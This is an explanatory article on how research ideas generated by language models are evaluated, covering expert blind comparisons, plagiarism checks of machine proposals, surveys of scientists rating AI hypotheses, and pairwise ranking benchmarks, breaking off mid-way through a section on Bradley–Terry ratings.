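# Can AI Generate Good Research Ideas? Expert Evaluations, and Benchmarks Built on Ideas That Models Extract from Papers

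## What a test of research ideas consists of

A test of research ideas measures how well a person or a machine can propose research worth doing. Researchers now give most such tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives a topic and writes a proposal, and somebody then has to decide whether the proposal is good, though nobody has yet done the research. Experts can give an opinion, or a team can carry out the proposal and see what happens. Both methods are slow and expensive, so many test designers use published papers and have a language model reduce each one to a short description of the question or idea behind it.

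### Gaps, questions, ideas and results

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) distinguish between a "gap", a "question" and an "idea", words that people often use interchangeably. A gap is a piece missing from the literature, such as a disagreement nobody has settled or an assumption nobody has tested. A research question turns the gap into something to investigate, without committing to a method or an answer. A *research idea* is a proposed question together with a way of answering it, described before any results exist.

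An invented example shows how a gap, a question, an idea and a result differ. Language models often state wrong answers with confidence. If no published method caught this well for obscure facts, that would be a gap. The question could be whether a model's answers in several languages show when it is guessing. The idea could be to ask the model the same thing in four languages and count the matching answers. A result, which an idea cannot contain, would be that the answers matched for 80% of the facts the model got right and 30% of those it got wrong.

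An idea becomes a *research proposal* when someone writes it out with its motivation, method and plan of experiments. Most tests prescribe a template, so that every proposal covers the same ground. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, use five fields, which the invented idea might fill like this:

| Field | The invented idea |
|---|---|
| Title | Agreement Across Languages as a Sign of Model Confidence |
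| Research question | Do a model's answers in several languages show when it is guessing? |
| Motivation | A fact the model has learned well should survive translation, and a guess may not. |
| Method | Ask each question in English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, translate the answers back, and use the share that match as a confidence score. |
| Experiment plan | Take 1,000 trivia questions with known answers. Compare the new score with the confidence the model states when asked, and see which better separates right answers from wrong ones. |

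*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from expert researchers with ideas from a model, using a template with seven fields. The fields include worked test cases, which show where the old method fails and the new one succeeds, and a fallback plan in case the idea doesn't work. Other templates are shorter and stricter. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) requires a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, and one statistic that must pass a threshold the model sets in advance.

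### From seed prompt to score

The invented idea begins with a *seed prompt*, which is the topic, question or set of papers that the model receives as its starting point. Suppose this one asks for new ways to measure how certain a language model is. A seed prompt can supply too much of the idea itself. If this one had also mentioned languages, half the idea would have come from the person who wrote the prompt.

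The model then generates ideas, either in response to a single request or as an *agent*, which takes many steps by itself and uses tools such as a literature search. Either way, it may keep producing the same few ideas or repeat one from a paper in its training data.

Good writing can also lead judges to rate a dull idea above a better one. Many designers therefore use *style normalisation*, in which a language model rewrites all the ideas, human and machine, in one format and tone so that judges cannot tell who wrote them. The rewriting can alter an idea, so in the 2024 comparison one author checked every human proposal by hand.

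A *judge* then assesses the proposal. This is either a person who works in the field (an expert judge) or a language model instructed to do the assessment (a model judge). An expert may not know that someone recently published the same idea, and a model may approve nearly every proposal.

The last step is to combine the judgements into a score. If three judges give the invented idea 8, 5 and 2, the average is 5, which does not show how widely they disagree.

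Scoring proposals one at a time also misses repetition across them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still repeat a handful of templates. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), instead scores whole sets of proposals by how closely they match what a research community went on to publish.

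### What judges look for

The review form that Si and colleagues gave their experts sets out the usual criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 10, with a description for most of the numbers. A 6 is roughly where an idea starts to pass:

| Criterion | What the judge asks | Meaning of a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Does the idea differ from existing work and bring fresh insight? | Notable differences, probably enough for a new paper |
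| Feasibility | Could a typical doctoral student carry it out in one to two months? | Yes, with reasonable planning |
| Expected effectiveness | Will it work, for instance better than existing methods? | A decent chance of moderate gains on a few benchmarks |
| Excitement | Would the finished project matter to the field? | Enough for a major conference, though perhaps somewhat incremental |
| Overall quality | How good is the idea, all told? | Just above the bar for a major conference |

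Another criterion is *soundness*, which *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as whether the planned experiments can rigorously test the hypothesis, whatever the merits of the hypothesis itself. The invented proposal falls short on soundness because its plan includes no comparison that asks the model four times in English. Asking four times may reveal guessing in any language, so if the method worked, nobody would know whether using several languages had helped.

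Studies can use the same word to mean different things, so their results for "novelty" or "feasibility" may not be comparable. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a large survey, defines feasibility as how well someone could design a concrete experiment to test the idea. An experiment that needs a new particle accelerator might score well on that definition, but it would fail the standard of what a doctoral student could do in two months. The survey judges novelty by what the idea adds to the material the model was working from, while the experts in the 2024 study had to consider everything that had appeared online. The survey also asks how likely the idea is to be true, which is different from asking whether a method will outperform its rivals.

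An idea can also score well on one criterion and poorly on another. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a recurring gap across benchmarks between how new an idea looks and how practical it is.

### Why there is no answer key

Unlike a mathematics exam, a test of research ideas has no answer key. For most of the criteria, graders have to predict, for example, whether the proposed method will work and whether anyone will care about it. The answers depend on experiments that nobody has run.

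Ding and colleagues distinguish novelty that judges perceive from novelty that turns out to be valid. They list the ways to check validity without a human opinion, and each needs something that a truly new idea may lack. Hiding a published paper to see whether the model rediscovers its finding only works if the finding already exists. Testing a hypothesis against data requires that someone has collected the data. Running a statistical test requires a hypothesis that can be tested that way today. The most valuable ideas are the most likely to be ones that none of these methods can check. In some parts of mathematics, however, a computer can check a proposed counterexample at once, although people still have to judge whether the problem was interesting.

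A second difficulty would remain even with better data. Sinhahajari and colleagues stress that one set of background papers can support many good questions. A model that misses the question the original researchers pursued may have generated another that is just as good.

### Scores, pairs and agreement

A judge can give each idea a score on its own (*single scoring*) or see two ideas and pick the better one (*pairwise comparison*). Pairwise comparison doesn't require the judge to decide what a score of 6 means, and it has a clear *chance level*, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50%. Xin and colleagues also ask for the best of four ideas, where the chance level is 25%.

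"Right" here usually means "in agreement with an expert", so it matters how much experts agree with one another. *Expert agreement* is how often other experts, judging independently, confirm one expert's preference or ranking. Suppose two experts judge the same 100 pairs of ideas, each picks the better idea 80 times, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both will be right on 64 pairs (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), so they will agree on 68. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 50. A flawless judge scored against the first expert's choices would get 80%, because 20 of those choices are mistakes.

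Even quite good experts can thus agree on only 68% of pairs, and a model that scores 65% against their choices may be better than it looks. But this calculation assumes that one idea in every pair is better than the other. If one expert prefers bold ideas and the other prefers safe ones, their disagreement isn't an error, and more careful judging won't remove it. Chance also has a large effect on agreement in small samples. Two people tossing coins will agree on six or more out of ten pairs over a third of the time.

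*Contamination*, the presence of a test paper or its content in the tested model's training data, can distort any of these numbers. The model can then produce the paper's idea from memory, which looks like insight to the judge. Designers try to prevent this by keeping the tasks private or using very recent material. *IdeaTaste*, for example, gives its agents the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with papers from 2026. Sinhahajari and colleagues accept the risk in order to have a larger benchmark, and report how often models reproduce the original paper's question, since memorisation would raise that rate.

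### Where the verdict comes from

Without an answer key, the verdict has to come from experts, outcomes or published papers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) relies on experts, scoring models by how often they prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced safety researchers. Kanke relies on outcomes and has every proposed experiment run, including those the model ranked last. A published paper can supply a *reference idea*, which serves as either the answer key or the human idea in a comparison. It can also supply a *borrowed label*, which is a verdict on the whole paper, such as its review score or citation count, that the test's designers treat as a verdict on the idea alone.

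A paper is too long to use directly, and it reveals its results. A language model therefore writes an *extracted description*, which is a question, idea or proposal drawn from a finished paper or an existing human proposal. Benchmarks use these descriptions in three ways.

- **Seed prompt.** Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read human-written proposals and work out questions that might have motivated them, and then had the model write new proposals in answer to those questions.
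- **Answer key.** Sinhahajari and colleagues reconstruct the questions behind 746 computer science papers and use them as reference points for the questions that models generate.
- **Item judged.** Ho and colleagues extract 1,099 proposals from conference submissions and ask models which are sound. The main labels are borrowed from reviewers who had read the full papers.

Extraction also causes problems. Suppose someone carried out the invented project and published it, and a model then wrote up the idea from the paper. The description might include the phrase "a reliable sign of guessing", which reveals to the judge that the method worked. This is *result leakage*, which occurs when a description meant to contain only the idea also reveals how the research turned out. A subtler problem is *hindsight*. The authors may have dropped the Hindi answers because they proved useless, and added the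 missing comparison in English because a reviewer required it. The extracted idea then looks cleaner and better planned than anything they could have written at the start, and a model's fresh proposal is judged against it.

### Why the question matters

AI companies have begun to hand research over to their own systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do safety research. People there still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Kanke cites a risk assessment of agents inside four leading laboratories, which found no evidence that any of the laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas. Researchers call skill at making these choices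 *research taste*, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists it among the areas where people still have an advantage.

Agents already decide what to try when people choose the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same fixed problems and let them design the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert attempts in less than half the computing time. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the older Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tested their own ideas on the safety problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best in seven days. After five more days, the agents had closed 97%.

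This result suggests an objection to judging ideas in advance: if experiments are cheap enough, agents can try everything, and volume may make up for poor taste. Anthropic raises this possibility, but it also says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single number to improve, and that most alignment problems are not so neat. The agents' best method brought no statistically significant gain when the company tried it on a production model.

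Plans to automate safety research must also cover less well-defined problems. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that automating safety research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety work must keep pace. Yet much of that work concerns the risks of future systems, and Baig and colleagues note that nobody has a ground truth to check it against. An agent that picks a bad direction in this work has no falling score to reveal the mistake, and it can spend a whole run of experiments on an idea that a good judge would have rejected at the start.

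## The blind comparison of expert and machine ideas

Si and colleagues ran the first large controlled comparison of research ideas from experts and from a language model. Earlier studies used only a few expert judges, kept the ideas very short, or left the judging to another model. In this study, 79 expert judges scored ideas without knowing where they came from, and rated the machine's ideas as more novel. The paper came out in 2024 and appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2025. The model was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores don't measure current systems.

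### The participants and the topics

The team recruited 49 people to write ideas and 79 to judge them. Twenty-four people did both, but nobody judged their own idea. The participants worked on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and each needed at least one paper at a major AI venue. Most were doctoral students (36 of the writers and 63 of the judges), so "expert" here usually means an active junior researcher. The median writer had ten papers, and 72 of the judges had reviewed for a major conference or journal.

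Each writer had ten days to produce one idea and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five highest-scoring ideas. Writers reported spending 5.5 hours on average. Judges received $25 per review and spent about half an hour on each. Two to four judges reviewed each idea, for a total of 298 reviews. Many judges checked the literature, since in 80 reviews they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new.

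All the ideas concerned prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions, without retraining it. The team chose prompting because such projects are cheap and it wanted ideas that other researchers could later carry out. The seven topics were bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty.

Writers chose their own topics, and the team matched each of their ideas with a machine idea on the same topic, so both sides had the same number of ideas on each topic. Without this matching, the model might have produced mostly ideas on safe topics, and the scores would have reflected which topics the judges liked. The writers and the model also received the same instructions, template and worked example.

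The judges saw ideas from three conditions, with 49 ideas in each:

- **Human ideas**, written by the recruited experts.
- **AI ideas**, which the system had ranked highest among its own proposals.
- **AI ideas with human selection**, which Chenglei Si, the paper's first author, picked by hand from the system's proposals.

About a third of the hand-picked ideas were also among the system's own top choices, so the two machine conditions overlap. The hand-picked condition also depends on the taste of one researcher, Si, who had expected the AI to win. The other two authors had expected no difference, and all three disclosed their expectations.

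### How the system produced its ideas

The system was deliberately simple because the aim was to test what a language model could do. It worked in five steps.

1. **Retrieval.** Claude searched Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, by keyword and by following references, until it had up to 120 papers on the topic. It then scored them for relevance, for whether they reported experiments, and for how likely they were to inspire new projects.
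2. **Generation.** Claude wrote 4,000 short seed ideas per topic. Each request contained example ideas that the team had summarised from good papers, and half of the requests also included ten retrieved abstracts. The system listed the titles of all its earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.
3. **Removal of duplicates.** A second, much smaller model converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compared these lists and discarded any idea with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one.
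4. **Expansion and filtering.** Claude expanded the surviving ideas into full proposals. It then compared each proposal with the ten most relevant papers it could find and dropped those that matched one, along with those that were impractical or inconsistent. This removed only about 1%.
5. **Ranking.** The proposals played a Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess in which each round pairs competitors with similar records. Claude chose the better proposal in each pair, and the winner gained a point. The team used five rounds, having checked the method against conference review scores.

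One of the study's most cited findings came from the third step, where only about 200 of the 4,000 seed ideas on a topic were distinct. New ideas repeated earlier ones more and more as the run went on, even though the instructions forbade repetition. The number of distinct ideas levelled off, so more output would have added very few.

Even 200 may be too high a count of distinct ideas. The authors show a few ideas alongside their closest matches, including the pair "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting". Both borrow the image of superposition from physics and have the model hold several answers at once before settling on a level of confidence. Their similarity was 0.77, so they count as two ideas under the 0.8 rule, while a pair based on fractals scored 0.81 and counts as one. The authors chose the cutoff by inspecting examples, and a slightly lower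 one would have left fewer ideas.

The tournament also ranked proposals only coarsely. Each round roughly halves the number of unbeaten proposals, so after five rounds about six out of 200 would have a perfect record (200 ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 6). The study needed eleven ideas for factuality, so the system had to include some without a perfect record.

### The scores

These are the average scores on the five criteria, over all reviews:

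| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas with human selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall quality | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

AI ideas scored an average of 0.8 points higher than human ideas for novelty. Individual scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the two groups overlap a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen novelty score for an AI idea would be higher than one for a human idea about 62% of the time. None of the averages for novelty or overall quality reaches 6, the passing level on the review form.

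Whether such gaps could be luck depends on what counts as one piece of evidence. No choice is perfect, so the study uses three tests. The first treats every review as a separate data point. This gives the largest sample, but three reviews of the same idea are not independent evidence about machine ideas, because one unusually original proposal would raise all three scores. The second test averages the reviews of each idea, which leaves 49 data points per condition. It still ignores differences between judges, so a machine idea could score well simply because it went to lenient ones. The third test therefore takes each judge who scored both kinds of idea and calculates the difference between their average score for machine ideas and their average for human ones.

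In an appendix, the authors also fit a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that here accounts for differences between ideas, judges and topics together. The table gives the p-value for each comparison with the human ideas, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no true difference. Values below 0.05, the usual threshold, are in bold.

| Criterion and condition | By review | By idea | By judge | Combined model |
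|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, AI | **<0.01** | **0.03** | **<0.01** | **0.02** |
| Novelty, AI with human selection | **<0.01** | **<0.01** | **<0.01** | **<0.01** |
| Excitement, AI | **0.04** | 0.08 | **0.01** | **0.04** |
| Excitement, AI with human selection | **<0.01** | **<0.01** | **<0.01** | **<0.01** |
| Effectiveness, AI | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.16 | **0.03** |
| Effectiveness, AI with human selection | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
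| Overall, AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Overall, AI with human selection | **0.04** | 0.06 | **0.01** | 0.06 |

The machine ideas score significantly higher than the human ones on novelty in every test, and on excitement in nearly every test. On overall quality, the ideas the system chose itself never differ significantly from the human ones, while the hand-picked ideas score significantly higher in two tests and narrowly miss significance in two others. The popular summary that AI had "better ideas" than researchers is therefore wrong, at least for the system working alone.

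The table omits feasibility because no test showed a significant difference. Si and colleagues describe the machine ideas in their abstract as slightly weaker on feasibility. The averages lean that way, but the study was too small to establish a difference.

The judges' written comments may help explain the scores. Judges often found the AI ideas vague about implementation. Some proposals used datasets that did not fit the question or left out an obvious comparison, and one called for retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, although the system had instructions to keep projects feasible. Human ideas stayed closer to known problems and methods, and judges tended to find them incremental but likely to work.

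### What the human ideas represent

The experts may not have submitted their best ideas. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on, so it was roughly typical for them. This isn't surprising, since a researcher with a really good idea has reasons to keep it, and the $300 payment is small compared with the value of a publication.

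The machine ideas went through a much stricter selection than the human ones. For each topic, the study used between four and eleven of about 200 distinct machine ideas, filtered from about 4,000 raw ones. It therefore compared the top few percent of the machine's output, by the machine's own ranking, with ordinary ideas from people who had a few hours to work on them.

This is defensible, because producing thousands of candidates cheaply is a real ability of language models, and a fair test should let them use it. The ranking was also poor, so the machine probably gained less from it than it could have. Si's picks mostly differed from the ranking's, and judges scored them higher on every criterion. But the experts produced their ideas on request, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with ideas that researchers choose to spend a year on. Si and colleagues saw this problem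 and registered a plan for a harder comparison, with papers accepted at a conference later in 2024.

The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones. Style normalisation preserved the content of each idea, so longer proposals stayed longer. The extra detail might have made the AI ideas seem more developed, but it might also have given judges more to criticise. The study can't separate these effects.

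### What the judges rewarded, and how far they agreed

The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) and novelty (0.73), and somewhat less with expected effectiveness (0.64). It had little relation to feasibility (0.10), so a judge could think a project nearly impossible for a doctoral student and still give it a good overall score.

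A proposal can do well on the criteria that drove the overall score before anyone has tried to carry it out. If AI ideas tend to be weak in execution, the overall score would barely reflect that. Judges who gave more weight to feasibility might have rated the human ideas as equal or better.

The judges also disagreed a great deal. Each idea's judges were randomly split into two halves. One half's scores were used to find the top and bottom quarter of all ideas, and the other half's scores to check whether those ideas fell on the same side. Over 20 random splits, agreement averaged 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 agreed 66.0% of the time, and reviewers of papers on language models at ICLR 2024 agreed 71.9% of the time. Agreement was probably higher there mainly because those reviewers were judging finished papers with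 results.

Agreement of 56% does not invalidate the novelty finding, because random disagreement adds noise equally to both conditions, and averaging over a hundred reviews per condition can still reveal a difference that no single review shows. Such low agreement does undermine any verdict on a single idea. Each idea had only two to four judges, so half a panel was often one person, whose opinion was a poor predictor of another judge's. An idea that scored well in this study may simply have had generous judges.

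Another possible cause of low agreement is that judges often fail to recognise earlier work. If they fail more often for one kind of idea than for the other, averaging more reviews won't remove the resulting bias.

### Were the novel ideas new?

One of the few machine proposals printed in full, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is meant to estimate how confident a language model should be in an answer. The model solves a problem several times by different routes and then checks each pair of solutions for consistency. The results form a graph in which each point is a solution and links connect solutions that support each other. A well-connected graph means high confidence.

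Three judges each gave this proposal a 6 for novelty. One had looked for earlier work with exactly the same idea and found none. The other two noticed that it resembled self-consistency, a well-known method that samples several answers and picks the most common one, but still thought it was new enough.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, matched the "resonance" proposal to a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, whose method also samples several answers, compares them in pairs and derives uncertainty from the resulting graph. Most of the proposal's method was already in that paper, though the "resonance" vocabulary was new. Gupta and Pruthi flagged two of the four machine proposals that Si and colleagues had printed as examples.

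They then looked for the same problem in a larger set of 50 machine-written research documents. They generated 36 with the system from the 2024 study, took the four printed examples, and added ten papers by the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for writing whole papers. Thirteen experts searched for earlier work that resembled each document. The experts often spent more than an hour on one document, about twice as long as the judges in 2024, and were told to presume that such work existed.

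The experts scored each document's similarity to existing work from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the document was completely novel, a 4 that it had borrowed a significant part of its method, and a 5 that its method matched existing work step for step. Gupta and Pruthi sent the suspected cases to the earlier papers' authors, who could confirm or correct the score. After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a score of 4 or 5, or 18 (36%) if claims that the original authors had not verified are included. Only two documents received a 1.

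Software did not do much better than inattentive human readers. The system's own novelty filter had checked the generated proposals and passed these. When Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, neither language models with a search tool nor the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught them reliably. The main difficulty was finding the right earlier paper, since models did better when they were given the source and asked to compare.

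The study won an award at ACL, the main conference in the field, but its peer reviewers raised two serious objections. One was that people who are told to presume plagiarism will see it. In the published review discussion, Gupta and Pruthi compared the task to looking for bugs in software, where someone who assumes there are bugs finds more of them and anyone can then confirm that they are real. The analogy is only partly right, because a bug makes a program fail, whereas similarity between methods is a matter of degree and somebody has to decide how much is too much. The original authors, who knew their own work best, lowered the experts' score by one point in a third of cases and by two or more in another 22%. The final figure of 24% includes these corrections, but they show how much a suspicious reader can overestimate plagiarism.

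Gupta and Pruthi call 24% a lower bound because one expert per document will miss some sources. That is a fair reason, but their total also includes the published examples that prompted the project, which may raise the figure. In an exploratory look at ten of these examples, the first author had scored six at 4 or higher before the checks with the original authors.

The other objection, that nobody searched human proposals in the same way, is more damaging. In response, Gupta and Pruthi used a model to extract complaints about copying from old peer reviews of human papers at four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The rates ran from 0.8% to 6.3%. But those reviewers had ordinary instructions, and a central part of Gupta and Pruthi's own argument is that experts with ordinary instructions overlook copying. The comparison is therefore between a deliberate search for copying and what reviewers happened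 to notice. Sakana's team replied that many of the missing citations were omissions of a kind common among human authors.

That reply is about blame, which is irrelevant to whether an idea is novel. An idea that already exists is not new, whether the model copied it, reinvented it or failed to cite it. The same is true of human ideas. Si and colleagues collected 50 of them and discarded one because it was essentially a paraphrase of an existing abstract.

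The size of the AI ideas' lead in novelty could depend heavily on the missing comparison, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 24% of the AI ideas in the 2024 study repeated earlier work, and judges who knew this would have given them a novelty score of 3 ("mostly not novel" on the form). If those ideas had originally received average scores, the AI average would drop from 5.64 to about 5.0, and the lead would shrink from 0.8 points to less than 0.2. At a score of 2, the lead would vanish. But if 24% of the human ideas also repeated earlier work and were scored 3, the human average would fall to about 4.4, and the AI ideas would again lead by 0.6.

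So the objection overturns the 2024 result only if the judges missed more borrowing from earlier work in the machine's ideas than in the human ones. There is some reason to suspect they did. Their comments describe the human ideas as visible extensions of known methods, which makes the borrowing easy to spot, while the machine's "Semantic Resonance" idea had a new name and a new metaphor that could hide it. But this is a guess from a few examples. To test it, experts would have to search equally hard for borrowing in both sets of ideas, without knowing which set was the machine's.

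## Expert ratings across the sciences and of newer models

Si and colleagues tested one model on one branch of computer science, and most of their judges were doctoral students. Later panels included biologists, doctors, physicists and more senior judges, and rated ideas from newer models. Because these panels also answered different questions, their results can't simply be combined with those from 2024.

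### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports ratings from the largest panel. The team invited 112,101 scientists who had recently posted preprints (papers released before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry or social science. Of these, 6,749 took part and 5,259 gave usable answers, which yielded 25,139 sets of ratings. Each scientist rated hypotheses that language models had proposed for the question behind their own paper.

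To turn a paper into a prompt, the team had OpenAI's o3-mini extract the authors' hypotheses, the puzzle they set out to solve, and the background facts a reader would need. The puzzle and background came only from the introduction and the review of earlier work, because later sections reveal the hypotheses. For a paper on fruit flies, the background was that gut bacteria had shortened the flies' lives in some experiments, lengthened them in others, and made no difference in the rest. The puzzle was why these results conflict. The authors' hypothesis, which the models did not see, was that the bacteria shorten life on a protein-rich diet and extend it on a protein-poor one. Each of 26 models received the puzzle and background and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

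A puzzle can give away its answer, since "Does A increase B?" nearly states the hypothesis that A increases B. The team therefore compared every sentence of a prompt with the authors' hypotheses and discarded the prompt if any was too similar. In a trial, the cutoff caught 95% of deliberate rewordings. Nearly all the authors were satisfied with the extractions. But when two annotators checked 300 of the remaining prompts, one found a clue to the authors' answer in 8% of them and the other in 18%. In most of these prompts, the puzzle named a goal, such as how to clear certain tumour cells after chemotherapy, which reveals the direction of the answer but not the answer.

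Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it in a future paper. Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field and lowest in social science.

Nineteen of the models answered without extended reasoning, and their hypotheses for the same paper were more alike than those of any other group. Hypotheses from different companies' models were as similar as those from the same company's models. The seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced more varied hypotheses, and their variety did not differ significantly from that of the human authors. This does not contradict the heavy repetition in the 2024 study, because each model in the survey answered each puzzle only once, so the survey did not test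 whether a model repeats itself over many answers.

### Why the models rarely predict that nothing will happen

The survey's title refers partly to null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. The team counted only genuine predictions of no effect, not the formal statement of "no difference" that accompanies many statistical tests. In one example, the authors predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their feelings about the opposing party, because those feelings rest on stable identities. Given the same puzzle, GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan the user was.

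Researchers rarely propose a null either. They did so in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4%. In 91% of the cases where the researchers proposed a null, none of the 26 models did.

The prompts might have caused this, since asking how A affects B implies that it does. But the models proposed nulls about as rarely when the team gave them the paper's introduction, with the hypotheses removed, instead of the puzzle. Another possible cause is that journals publish few null results, so the training data contain few. Hindsight is harder to rule out, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have settled on a null only after an early experiment found nothing. The team acknowledges that authors drew on preliminary results that no prompt can supply. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what the authors had already learned rather than the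 models' ability to generate null hypotheses.

### What made scientists willing to pursue an idea

Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how probable they thought it was. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another on probability, willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, other things being equal. An extra point added only 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

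Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and they were more willing to pursue them even after the team controlled for those ratings. This could be a bias towards the familiar, but the scientists also knew how their own studies had turned out. If the data had supported their hypothesis, they had good reason to think a similar one was probably true.

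Highly cited scientists rated the ideas' quality about the same as others did, but they were slightly less willing to pursue any of the ideas. The difference in willingness between the least and most cited scientists was only about 0.16 points on the nine-point scale.

All participants knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have raised or lowered their ratings. About one in twenty invited scientists gave usable answers. They resembled the rest in age, output, citations and earlier work involving AI, but such records don't show whether they like the idea of AI doing science. The scientists never rated human hypotheses on the same scale, so the survey doesn't show whether the AI hypotheses were better or worse than human ones. None of the 26 models is newer than 2025.

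### What interests the head of a research group

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, asked more senior judges a simpler question: how interesting they found an idea. The 110 judges all led research groups at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation. All but six worked at natural science institutes, and the median judge had published 36 papers.

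The ideas came from SciMuse, a system that suggests joint projects for two researchers. It uses a knowledge graph of 123,128 scientific concepts, which links two concepts if they have appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. SciMuse finds the concepts each researcher works on, takes one from each, and prompts GPT-4 for a surprising project that combines them. To test whether the graph helped, Gu and Krenn used three kinds of prompt. Some contained a pair of concepts that a separate model predicted would attract many citations, others contained a random pair, and the rest contained only the titles of the two researchers' recent papers.

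The judges rated 4,451 ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average rating was 2.40. The most common was 1, given to 37% of the ideas, while a quarter received a 4 or 5. Using the graph had no visible benefit. Of the ideas from high-citation pairs, 23% received a 4 or 5, compared with 25% for random pairs and 26% for titles alone.

The figure of "a quarter" is hard to interpret because nobody had measured how often a group leader finds a human colleague's suggestion interesting. A revised version of the paper includes a small test of this. Seven doctoral students wrote 148 ideas from the same kind of material that the models received, with ten minutes per idea and no internet. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, wrote another 160. Six group leaders in fields related to physics rated the ideas without knowing which ones the students had written.

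| Source of the ideas | Average interest (1 to 5) | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 2.47 | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2.50 | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.58 | 32.5% |

GPT-5.2 leads the students by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so either could be ahead. The true margin is probably wider, because the calculation assumes the ratings are independent, although only six people gave them. The students worked in a hurry and without the literature. Still, their scores suggest that the low average in the main study reflects demanding judges as well as weak ideas.

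Judges gave lower ratings the further the proposed partner's field was from their own. They may dislike interdisciplinary projects, or they may prefer ideas about their own subject. The study can't separate these explanations, because a partner from a more distant field always moves the project further from the judge's own work. The second explanation would fit what the larger survey found.

Gu and Krenn define interest as enough curiosity to give an idea further thought. A judge could give a 5 to an idea they wouldn't spend a year on or don't think is feasible. So although judges found a quarter of the ideas interesting, far fewer may be worth carrying out.

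### Ranking models by their wins

In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists, from doctoral students to faculty members, compared pairs of proposals instead of scoring them. They didn't know which systems had written the proposals, and they cast more than 6,000 votes in total. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in. They could also call a tie or declare both ideas bad.

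The comparison covered 24 systems, made up of 14 models and five agent designs, with each design run on both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2. Every system received the titles and abstracts of the works that a published paper cites, and had to find a gap and propose a new method without searching for anything else. Such a reading list is a generous seed prompt, because the original authors chose those works to lead up to their own idea.

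The models had probably seen many of the original papers in training, since the papers were up to five years old and had at least ten citations each. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how closely each proposal resembled the original paper. Proposals from higher-rated systems were no closer to the originals than those from other systems, so memory of the papers does not seem to explain the ranking.

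The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings. It gives each system *i* a single strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that the chance of beating system *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

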